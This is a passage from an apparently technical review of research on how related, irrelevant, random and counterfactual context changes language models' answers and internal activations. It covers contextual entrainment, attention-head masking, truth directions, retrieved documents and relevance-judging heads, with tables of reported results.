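| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

The four older models lost between 3.7 and 6.9 points, and the two newest lost 1.3 and 0.5. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected on the film reviews too, but the smaller models in those families were affected more.

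### Whether newer models still respond

Flan-PaLM scored between 63.8% and 65.8% on GSM8K with every version of the rationale, including the one about Patricia's hair with the wrong numbers, and 21.8% without rationales. Any rationale improved its score by signaling that it should write out its steps. In terms of the three contrasts, the generic effect accounted for the whole improvement.

Even that benefit has mostly disappeared in later models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave maths problems to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, among others, and told them to reason step by step. Demonstrations appeared to help at first because of a flaw in the scoring. A common evaluation program took the last number in a response as the answer, but models without demonstrations often put their answer elsewhere, inside a box as instructed. The demonstrations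 had taught models to put the answer last. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the strong models did as well or better without demonstrations in most cases.

They then damaged the demonstrations for three sizes of Qwen2.5 by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy hardly changed in most settings. Weaker and older models, such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, still gained from intact demonstrations.

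Cheng and colleagues say that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest that examples can change a model's answers without much changing its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same accuracy on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but only about half of its errors in each condition were on the same problems: 91 errors were common to both conditions, 92 occurred only without demonstrations and 91 only with them. A random control is needed to tell whether the content of the demonstrations changed the answers or any extra text would have, because accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

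Demonstrations can do more harm than good in reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used high-quality solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations and found that accuracy fell as they added more. Having the model first turn the examples into explicit general insights recovered some of the benefit.

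The early results were probably right about the models they tested, but they don't carry over to the strongest current models on the same kinds of task. A model that can already solve grade-school problems gains nothing from the worked example about Leah's chocolates, so removing parts of that example can't show which parts matter. Demonstrations are also less common in practice than they were. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) points out that most prompts now describe a task instead of demonstrating it.

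The better test is a task the model could not have known beforehand. Wang and colleagues called for such benchmarks in 2022. The simplest version uses arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the model can learn only from the examples.

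## Factual questions after related, unrelated and random text

Experiments with labels like "foo" and "bar" test whether a model can learn something new from its context. Niu and colleagues instead asked about simple facts, such as the capital of Canada and the colour of a mango, which the model could already answer, and tested whether unnecessary context changed its answers.

They took the facts from LRE, a dataset by Evan Hernandez and colleagues that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, e.g. (Canada, capital, Ottawa). LRE has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Niu and colleagues kept 15 relations and dropped those that were too obscure for some of the models (the archenemies of superheroes, for example). Templates turn one triple into a statement, which serves as the context, and another triple into a question. For the question "What color are mangoes on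 the inside? They are", where the right answer is "orange", the four conditions look like this:

| Condition | Context | How they built it | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | Same relation, different subject and object | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | A relation with no subjects or objects in common | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | One token drawn from a collection of American English texts | Promotion |
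| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | A related statement with a false object | green |

The distractor is the word in the context that competes with the right answer. None of the four contexts mentions mangoes, so even the related one only indicates what kind of answer to give. The counterfactual context is false about bananas but does not contradict anything the model has learned about mangoes.

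Niu and colleagues recorded the logits and probabilities of the right answer and the distractor, with and without the context, for up to 100,000 pairs per relation. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models.

### Any word in the context becomes more likely

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after adding the context:

| Context | Distractor, logit | Distractor, probability | Right answer, logit | Right answer, probability |
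|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

Language models give a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the context, whether or not it is related to the question. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. It happened in all five models and all three conditions, with average logit rises between 1.4 and 4.9. For example, when the question asks for a colour, a random word like "promotion" gains 4 points of logit just by being in the prompt. A random word still almost never becomes the answer, because its initial probability is so low that even a tenfold rise leaves it under 1%. Related distractors are more likely to become the answer because they were plausible to begin with.

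Entrainment differs from a known kind of copying. If a prompt contains the sequence A B and later A again, a model tends to predict B, even when A and B are meaningless. That copying needs the repeated A as a trigger, and "Promotion" has no such trigger. In the related condition, the question repeats some of the context's wording, so both effects could contribute.

The size of the effect depends on the text's meaning. After the false statement about bananas, "green" rose further and ended higher than "white" did after the true one. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that models are especially vulnerable to misinformation. The ranking of the other conditions depends on whether the effect is measured in logits or probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the irrelevant distractor's logit rises more than the related one's (4.9 against 4.1), but the related one gains about ten times as much probability.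 The starting logit also matters. After a question about the inside of a fruit, colours already have high logits, and a related colour's logit rises by only 1.2.

For the right answer, the averages yield the three contrasts used for the Greek question:

| Model | Related minus irrelevant | Irrelevant minus random | Random minus none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.98 | −0.06 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +1.77 | +1.06 | −0.95 |
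| Llama-2-13B | +1.56 | +0.38 | −1.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | +2.25 | +1.12 | −2.18 |
| GPT-2 XL | +1.07 | +0.26 | −0.37 |

The relevance contrast is the largest in every model, and a random word always lowers the score of the right answer. The middle column suggests that a sentence about Ottawa usually leaves that score higher than a random word does, but it compares a full sentence with one token, so it is weak evidence about coherence.

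### What "irrelevant" lumps together

On average, the related statements raise the logit of the right answer, and the other contexts mostly lower it. Niu and colleagues object to calling all such contexts irrelevant because of these opposite effects.

The results for single relations vary even more. In six relations, including the one that matches stars to constellations, related statements lowered the logit of the right answer. In the relation that matches countries to their languages, irrelevant statements raised the probability of the right answer from 0.23 to 0.56, as did related statements, while a random word lowered it to 0.18. This relation includes the prompt about Argentina that Llama continued with "love" and "football". Irrelevant statements may help here because any plain statement of fact makes a factual continuation more likely.

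*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) also found that the errors caused by irrelevant text are systematic and reflect a flawed kind of generalisation. The model narrows the answer to a class, then selects a member of that class using features of the context or the question.

In *ENTRAP-VL*, Goyal, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that even four conditions are too coarse for models that process images as well as text. They classify a context separately by its association with the scene and by its truth. One item pairs a photograph of the Taj Mahal with a question about the creatures flying above it, which are birds. Kites and drones are associated with this scene because they fly, while cats and fish are not, even though they are taxonomically closer to birds. A statement that is false of the picture but possible elsewhere also differs from one that is false in general. Goyal and colleagues built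 1,500 items along these lines for others to use and did not test any models themselves.

### The heads that carry the distractor

All the models here are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's representation of the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. Niu and colleagues looked for a small set of heads that produces entrainment.

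Switching heads off one at a time would miss heads that work together, and there are far too many combinations to try. So they learned a mask, which is a set of switches, one per head. A head that is off contributes zero. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, needs quantities it can adjust a little at a time, and a switch is either on or off. Each head therefore gets an adjustable number that sets the probability of its switch being off. The training procedure draws the switches at random from these probabilities, runs the model, and uses a smooth approximation of the switches to work out how to adjust the numbers. It tries to minimise

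loss = *ℓ*(distractor) − *ℓ*(right answer) + *λ* × (expected share of heads switched off),

where *ℓ* is a logit and *λ* sets the price of each extra head. The search used 80% of the facts in a relation, with separate facts for choosing the best mask and for testing it.

For countries and their capitals, the mask switched off 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Its effect on the test facts was:

| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, context |
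|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distractor, logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Distractor, average rank | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads turned off, the context raises the distractor's logit by 0.14 instead of 4.24. It still raises the right answer's logit by 1.72, so the useful hint seems to reach the answer without these heads. The gap between the two logits is wider than with no context, as one might expect, because the loss rewards widening the gap even beyond its original level.

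One example suggests that these heads do more than copy words from the context. The context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question was about the capital of Nigeria. Llama ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth. With the heads switched off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. The context suggests "Berlin" but does not contain it, so Niu and colleagues' definition of entrainment does not cover this word, even though it was the stronger of the two distractions.

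The damage to other abilities was small on most measures. Average accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. The model also got slightly worse at correcting misspelled words and translating from a few examples. For facts from other relations, Niu and colleagues mainly counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top three or top ten, because many questions have several good answers (apples can be red or green). If only the top answer counts, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72.0% to 54.5%, while accuracy on the languages of countries rose from 37.0% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure too unstable to use, which is fair, but the claim of little damage then depends on the more lenient measures.

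### Whether each relation has its own heads

Different relations produced different masks, from 30 heads for languages to 110 for companies and their products. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads belong to particular tasks rather than to the model as a whole. Their own checks make this less certain. They repeated the search for capitals five times and got between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs shared between 32% and 55% of the heads that either had found, far above the 3–5% expected by chance, but two searches on the same relation can still differ in most of the heads they find. The original 36 heads for capitals also worked on other relations. They were almost as good as the relation's own heads for largest cities, but much worse for the colours of fruit.

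Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly in the same model, with 19 relations in four families (such as parts and wholes). They put a true statement about another subject before each question and defined recovery as

*R* = (rise in the gap from switching heads off) / (fall in the gap from adding the statement),

where the gap is the right answer's logit minus the distractor's. If *R* is 1, switching off the heads exactly undoes the harm. They left out the quarter of test prompts in which the statement did little harm or the model did not favour the right answer to begin with.

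Sets of 80 heads from searches on a single relation had an average recovery of 1.40 on that relation. A set of 80 from one search over a mixture of relations did slightly better, at 1.46, and 75 of those heads were also found by at least one single-relation search. Random heads had no effect or made things worse. Single-relation sets still worked best on their own relation, and somewhat better within its family than outside it. The relations therefore appear to share a core set of heads, with smaller additions for particular relations. The set from the mixed search also did less damage on questions without a distractor, perhaps because a search on one relation picks up heads the model needs to recall those facts.

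### Larger models

Niu and colleagues saw no difference between their smaller and larger models. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found one over a wider range, using the Cerebras-GPT family from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The average rise in the distractor's logit was:

| Context | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 |
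| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The counterfactual statements are false about the subject of the question itself, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital. The rises roughly follow a power law, *E* = *aN*ᵇ, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* is −0.33 for counterfactual statements and +0.22 for random words. The Pythia models, a second family, show the same four directions.

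Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at reproducing what is in the context and at rejecting content that conflicts with what they know, but that the second ability only helps when the content is meaningful. They are wrong that irrelevant contexts lack propositional content, since "Dolphins are mammals" is a complete and true statement. The effect of some coherent sentences falls with model size while the effect of others rises, so the direction depends on relevance to the question rather than coherence. Both model families date from 2023 and are far smaller than current leading models, so the trend may not continue.

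### From single words to sentences

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured the effect on whole sentences. After "Paris is part of France", they asked which country Tokyo is in, and computed how probable the model found the sentence about Paris as its reply. For a context sentence *c* of *n* tokens and a question *q*, their measure is

*E* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *c*, *q*, *c*₁…*c*ᵢ₋₁) − log *p*(*c*ᵢ | *q*, *c*₁…*c*ᵢ₋₁)].

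Having the sentence in the prompt raised the log-probability per token by an average of 2.02 across three models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. This increase makes each token about 7.5 times as probable.

The figure probably includes some of the older kind of copying, which needs a repeated phrase to trigger it. When the model scores "France" in the reply, "Paris is part of" has already appeared twice.

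Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and measured the percentage they got right:

| Context | Average of all six | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| True, about another subject | 55.9 | 44.7 | 73.0 |
| False, about the question's subject | 46.5 | 22.4 | 55.3 |
| The model's own answer | 69.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |

A true related statement substantially hurts performance here, although it made the right answer more probable in the earlier experiment. The two results are compatible because, in Llama-3.1-8B, related statements raised the distractor's logit about five times as much as the right answer's, so the distractor could overtake it in some cases. The sentences in the second row have no unrelated or random counterpart, so the table does not show how much of the drop any added text would cause. In the last row, repeating the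 model's own answer added a sentence but no new information. This changed the scores of five of the six models by 4 points or less, while the tuned Gemma-2-9B lost 28. A large effect from added text alone is therefore unlikely in most of the models, unless seeing a correct answer in the prompt offset it.

The effect extends to opinions. Liu and Chu gave the models a statement about one topic, such as having immigrants as neighbours, and then asked a survey question about another, such as the importance of family. When models would have answered in favour without the statement, they still did so 82% of the time after a favourable statement and 73% of the time after an opposed one.

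Model size had mixed effects on the gain for a repeated sentence. For opinion statements, the gain fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest, while for false factual statements it rose slightly. Kukreja and colleagues found that the gain for single words fell steeply with size.

Liu and Chu then searched for heads by training a similar mask for each of 16 relations. They called a head shared if at least half of the masks switched it off. Shared heads made up 2–4% of the total.

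| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5 | 60.7 |
| Random | 2.01 | 73.4 | 58.8 |
| Each relation's own | 0.05 | 70.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2 | 64.5 |

Here too, some heads are involved in many relations. In the table, a true related statement lowers accuracy by 16.8 points with every head on. With each relation's own heads off, entrainment almost disappears, but the statement still lowers accuracy by 8.6 points. About half of the harm therefore seems to come from something other than entrainment.

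### Stories that only seem coherent

The Dutch stories about Megan and her fruit test the same tendency where coherence, and not a fact, is at stake. "Again" sends the reader back to look for an earlier event of the same kind. In a coherence illusion, something similar but wrong passes for that event, and an incoherent story seems fine. The table gives the average surprisal that Takmaz and colleagues measured for "an apple" at the end of the story, in bits, in two of the Dutch models. (One more bit of surprisal means that the model gave the words half the probability.)

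| Megan ate | She did not eat | Coherent ending | GEITje, 7 billion parameters | GPT-Neo, 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an apple | an apple | Yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| an apple | a pear | Yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| a pear | an apple | No | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| a pear | a pear | No | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The stories in the second and third rows each mention an apple once before the ending, so the difference between them reflects coherence rather than the presence of the word. This difference is 3.9 bits for GEITje and 0.9 for GPT-Neo. The stories in the third and fourth rows are both incoherent, but only the third mentions an apple before the ending. They differ by 8.9 bits for GEITje and 5.2 for GPT-Neo. For GEITje, mentioning an apple in an incoherent story makes the ending about 460 times as probable, while making the story coherent as well makes it about 15 times more probable again.

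The matching distractor lowers GEITje's surprisal by 8.9 bits in incoherent stories and by only 1.1 bits in coherent ones. However, it supplies the first mention of an apple in the incoherent stories and the second in the coherent ones. The difference may therefore not be an interaction with coherence, since a second mention may lower surprisal less in any story.

Another set of stories has two characters and no negation. The manager eats a pear, the assistant eats an apple, and later the manager "again" eats an apple. GEITje's surprisal is still higher for this ending than for the coherent version with one apple (8.5 bits against 4.9). GPT-Neo's hardly differs (9.5 against 9.4), as if its predictions depended on the apple being mentioned but not on who ate it. People show some of the same weakness. In the original experiments, a matching distractor made people read incoherent endings faster,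 and the models' surprisal at the ending predicted how long readers looked at it.

To find the heads involved, Takmaz and colleagues used attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention over the preceding words:

*H* = −Σⱼ *a*ⱼ log₂ *a*ⱼ,

where *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that goes to word *j*. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, they compared each head's entropy at "again" between the two kinds of incoherent story, with and without the apple. They then switched off the 25 heads with the largest difference. Surprisal stayed the same in the stories with two pears and changed in the other three conditions. Switching off the same heads had a similar effect on the stories with two characters. In a third set, built around "too" instead of "again", all four conditions changed.

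Takmaz and colleagues conclude that these heads help the model track what "again" refers back to, including when the link is an illusion. The result fits equally well with a simpler account, in which the heads merely carry earlier words forward, as the entrainment heads do. The stories with two pears are the only ones that never mention an apple before the ending, so such heads would have no effect there. Switching off 25 random heads would show whether the choice of heads matters, and testing the entrainment heads on the same stories would show whether the two sets have the same function.

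## Relevant and random context inside the model

Two contexts can produce the same answer through different computations, and a context can change much of what happens inside a model without changing its answer. Researchers therefore compare activations, the numbers a model computes between its input and its output, to find out whether relevance and consistency affect the computation differently.

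For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries, so it can be treated as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a pattern of increases and decreases across the entries. If the points for true statements tend to lie on one side of the points for false ones, the direction from false to true is called a truth direction. Most of the experiments below use the point at the last token of the prompt, because the model uses that point to predict the first word of its answer.

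### A truth direction with and without context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, estimated a truth direction for each statement twice, once with a context and once without. They told the model either to support the statement or to refute it. For "Greece is in Europe", supporting it gives a true completion and refuting it gives a false one. For a false statement it is the other way round. In every layer, they took the activations *a* from which the model produces the first token of each completion, and subtracted one from the other:

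*v* = *a*(true) − *a*(false).

Call this vector *v*_c with context and *v*_n without. The two measures are the angle between the vectors and their relative magnitude:

θ = arccos( *v*_c · *v*_n / (|*v*_c| |*v*_n|) )

relative magnitude = |*v*_c|² / |*v*_n|².

An angle of 0° means that the context left the direction unchanged. A relative magnitude above 1 means that the context moved the true and false completions further apart. In two dimensions, if *v*_n is (2, 0) and *v*_c is (2, 2), then θ is 45° and the relative magnitude is 2. (The formula squares the lengths, so a value of 1.34 means that the distance grew by 16%.)

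Neither measure depends on which statements are true, because reversing a statement's truth label flips the sign of both vectors and leaves the angle and the ratio unchanged. They measure how a context changes the gap between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, which is narrower than "truth" suggests.

The experiment covered Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, and eight datasets, including fact-checks, film synopses and legal texts. In all four models, θ was close to 90° in the early layers, fell to a minimum in the middle layers, and then levelled off or rose again. Unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space are almost always about 90° apart, so the early layers probably have no common direction for the context to preserve. In the final layer, context increased Llama's separation on seven of the eight datasets, by up to 1.34. Results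 for the other models were mixed.

### Five kinds of random context

Adarsh and colleagues then replaced the relevant context with five others, each closer to it than the last:

| Control | What it keeps | Word count matched to the relevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | Nothing but strings separated by spaces | Yes |
| Random words | Real English words | Yes |
| Grammatical nonsense | Words in sentence patterns, as in Chomsky's sentence | Yes |
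| Wikipedia paragraphs | Coherent prose on another subject | Yes |
| Shuffled contexts | Coherent prose of the same kind, from another statement | Only across the dataset as a whole |

Matching words does not match tokens, since a string like "xqvbt" usually takes several tokens and a common word takes one.

The next table shows θ after relevant context minus θ after each control in the final layer, in degrees, averaged over the eight datasets.

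| Control | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | SmolLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | +3.8 | +4.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 |
| Random words | +5.1 | +5.7 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Grammatical nonsense | +3.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | +4.8 | +7.4 | −4.3 | +1.3 |
| Shuffled contexts | +2.9 | +5.5 | −4.9 | −0.8 |

The same differences for relative magnitude are:

| Control | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | SmolLM |
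|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.08 | +0.16 |
| Random words | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Grammatical nonsense | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Shuffled contexts | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

The shuffled contexts give the best comparison for relevance because they are as coherent as the relevant contexts and of the same kind. Compared with shuffled contexts, relevant ones turn the vector further in Llama and Mistral and lengthen it in Qwen and SmolLM. Adarsh and colleagues conclude that relevance mainly affects the vector's direction in larger models and its magnitude in smaller ones, perhaps because smaller models have fewer dimensions for separating contexts. But the four models come from four different families, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of their other differences.

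They also tested only for a larger change after relevant context. Relevant context had a significantly larger θ in 24 of Llama's 40 comparisons and 27 of Mistral's, but in only 4 of Qwen's and 7 of SmolLM's. A strict correction for the number of tests leaves 18, 21, 3 and 1, respectively. Qwen's low count leaves out some large differences in the opposite direction. On the geography statements, shuffled contexts turned its vector 12.8° further than relevant ones did. Relevance may well affect the vector's direction in Qwen too, but with the sign reversed.

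Part of the directional effect may also come from disagreement with prior knowledge. For the same statements, one dataset supplies both a relevant context that contradicts what a model is likely to have learned and one that agrees with it. In Llama, the contradicting contexts turned the vector 13° to 22° further than the controls did. For the agreeing contexts, the difference ranged from −10° to +2.5°. Without the contradicting contexts, Llama's averages in the first table fall to between 1.2° and 2.9°.

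### What the ladder shows about consistency

Adarsh and colleagues compared each control only with relevant context, not with the other controls. Subtracting one control's difference from another's compares the two controls, though without a significance test. Replacing grammatical nonsense with irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs adds coherence and changes θ by −1.5° in Llama, +0.2° in Mistral, +4.1° in Qwen and −2.2° in SmolLM, so coherence has no consistent effect on direction.

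It has a more regular effect on magnitude. The same step raises relative magnitude by 0.12 in Llama, 0.07 in SmolLM and 0.03 in Mistral, and leaves it about the same in Qwen. Magnitude rises on six of the eight datasets in Llama and seven in SmolLM. Going from random words to grammatical nonsense, which adds only grammar, has little effect in any model.

Llama's average relative magnitude after relevant context is 1.15, which puts the whole ladder on one scale:

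| Llama's context | Relative magnitude |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.93 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 0.96 |
| None | 1.00 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 1.09 |
| Relevant | 1.15 |

Random words pull the two completions slightly closer together, and any coherent paragraph pushes them apart. Relevance separates them further, but by a smaller amount. Comparing only relevant text with random words would have attributed the whole difference to relevance. Coherence may not be the cause of the larger effect either, because switching from random dictionary words to Wikipedia text also makes the words more common.

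Consistency also affects a model's activations when there is no question for the text to be relevant to. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) compared coherent and shuffled text by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe a set of activations. This number rose with the model's width for shuffled text but did not rise significantly for coherent text.

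Tracing such a difference to particular parts of the model is harder. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier picked out the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words, and argued that these neurons form a language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that this method may simply find outlier neurons. Switching those off could damage the model in general rather than its language in particular.

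### When the direction is estimated afresh

Adarsh and colleagues computed a new vector for every context, which makes differences between the vectors hard to interpret. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations along one direction. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a question truthfully for an ally and falsely for a rival, under instructions with different wordings. He trained a new probe for the true answer on each wording and also tested a frozen probe, trained only on a reference wording. For one wording, both probes were perfect on the ally's trials, but on the rival's trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An estimated direction can therefore change because of how it was estimated, even when the old direction still works.

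Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions differ between layers and kinds of task, and that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them significantly. A result from one prompt template may therefore not carry over to another.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, estimated a factuality direction in Gemma-3-27B from general yes/no questions and kept it fixed while they replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. On questions relevant to the conversation, the factual and non-factual answers switched sides along this direction. On general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, they stayed roughly where they had been. Both sets of questions followed the same conversation,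 so neither its length nor the mere presence of text can explain the difference. Relevance was not sufficient, though, since a science-fiction story about a model becoming conscious had a much weaker effect on questions about its subject.

### Retrieved documents

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) examined three kinds of document in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds fetched documents to the prompt. One of their questions was who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967.

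| Their name | Example | In the terms used above |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A passage on guitar smashing that names Jimi Hendrix | Relevant |
| Distracting | A podcast blurb about Monterey Pop that never mentions Hendrix | Same subject, no answer |
| Random | A passage about film casting, retrieved for another question | Irrelevant but coherent |

Their "random" documents are ordinary prose, so they correspond to the honey passage, not the dictionary words. The design compares two degrees of relevance but does not vary consistency.

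Yeh and Li tested Gemma-3-27B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B on four sets of questions, and compared final-layer activations with and without a document. They expected relevant documents to move the activation and random ones to leave it alone. The opposite happened. To measure the gap, they trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart and took the average distance of the activations from its dividing boundary, after scaling them all to the same length. These are the distances for TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions:

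| Model | No document vs random | No document vs relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.54 | 0.25 |

The probe was highly accurate in both comparisons, so relevant documents also change the model's activations detectably, though less than random documents do. There is no equivalent probe accuracy for distracting documents, but in plots of the activations they generally stayed closer to the no-document case than random documents did.

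Larger shifts in activations came with more refusals. On quiz questions that Gemma could answer without help, the instruction-tuned version declined to answer 98% of the time after a random document, 62% after a distracting one and 3% after a relevant one. The base version declined less than 5% of the time after any of them, and its activations hardly differed across document types. Yeh and Li infer that models internally detect uninformative context and switch to a refusal mode, which instruction tuning greatly strengthens.

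The differences at the final layer may have a simpler explanation. The activation at that layer determines the first word of the answer, so it must differ between a model about to decline and one about to name Hendrix, whatever led to the refusal. The earlier layers are more informative. In Llama 4 Scout, the activations for the three kinds of document overlapped at layer 12, and those for random documents had separated by layer 23, about halfway through the model. Those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and never separated fully. The activations therefore reflect a mismatch of subject well before they reflect the absence of an answer.

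After layer 35, the activations with relevant documents moved back towards those with no document. Yeh and Li take this as a sign that later layers rely more on information stored in the model than on the retrieved documents. The activations may also converge because both conditions lead to the same first word.

Yeh and Li also put one relevant document among three distracting or random ones. The activations stayed close to those with the relevant document alone, and a probe usually distinguished poorly between the relevant document alone and the mixture with distracting ones. The exception was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps, where the probe was 98% accurate for Gemma and 93% for Llama.

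The two studies seem to disagree about whether relevant or irrelevant context changes a model more because they measured different things. Adarsh and colleagues subtracted one activation from another with the same context, which cancels any shift common to both. They also told the model what to answer and dropped the statements on which it did not comply, so their results exclude refusals. Yeh and Li measured the whole shift, including refusals. An irrelevant document can shift the activation a lot while barely changing the gap between supporting and refuting a statement.

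### Heads that judge relevance

In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether a document answers a query, and looked for the attention heads responsible for its "yes" or "no" answer. They cut the relevant and irrelevant documents for each query to the same length. The irrelevant documents came from the top 100 results of a keyword search, so they resemble Yeh and Li's distracting documents more than their random ones.

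Their method, activation patching, takes three runs. The model first reads the relevant document, and the experimenter stores its activations. It then reads the irrelevant document. In the last run it reads the irrelevant document again, but with one component's activation replaced by the stored one. If *D* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the component's effect is

(*D*_patched − *D*_irrelevant) / (*D*_relevant − *D*_irrelevant).

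A value of 1 means that this one component restores the "yes" completely, and 0 means that it does nothing.

Effects appeared first at the document's tokens in early layers, then at the instruction in middle layers, and from about layer 15 at the last token. Most heads had an effect near zero. Two heads stood out at the last token, and the one in the final layer directly raises the score of "yes" or "no". A few heads in layers 8 and 10 seem to compare the query with the document, but even the strongest had an effect of only about 0.1.

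Liu and colleagues then replaced each selected head's output with its average value. The first two columns are F1 scores for judging one document and for comparing two, where guessing gives about 0.5. The third measures how well the model reorders search results by judging them one at a time, where the original order scores 0.51.

| Heads removed | One document | Two documents | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
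| None | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| All four groups | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Removing 80 selected heads, under 8% of the total, destroys the model's ability to judge relevance, while removing 80 random heads has almost no effect. The selected heads are therefore necessary for the task, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that they are sufficient. It is also unclear whether they are specific to relevance. For single documents, about four fifths of the drop in performance comes from the 20 heads at the last token, where the model turns its judgement into a word. Those heads might be just as necessary for any yes/no question. A better control would remove them and ask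 the model whether Greece is in Europe. Comparing the selected heads with the entrainment heads in the base version of the same model would also show whether judging a context and copying from it rely on the same parts of the model.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model does not use it. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict human relevance judgements from the activations of six models. The probes did poorly in early layers and best in middle-to-late ones. In several models, they predicted the human judgements as well as or better than the model's own written judgements did. One model, Aya-Expanse-8B, labelled 95% of documents relevant in a set where half were. The comparison favours the probe somewhat,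 because the probe is trained on human labels, which reflect how strict the judges were, while the model gets only a written instruction.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. When the model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right one 74% of the time.

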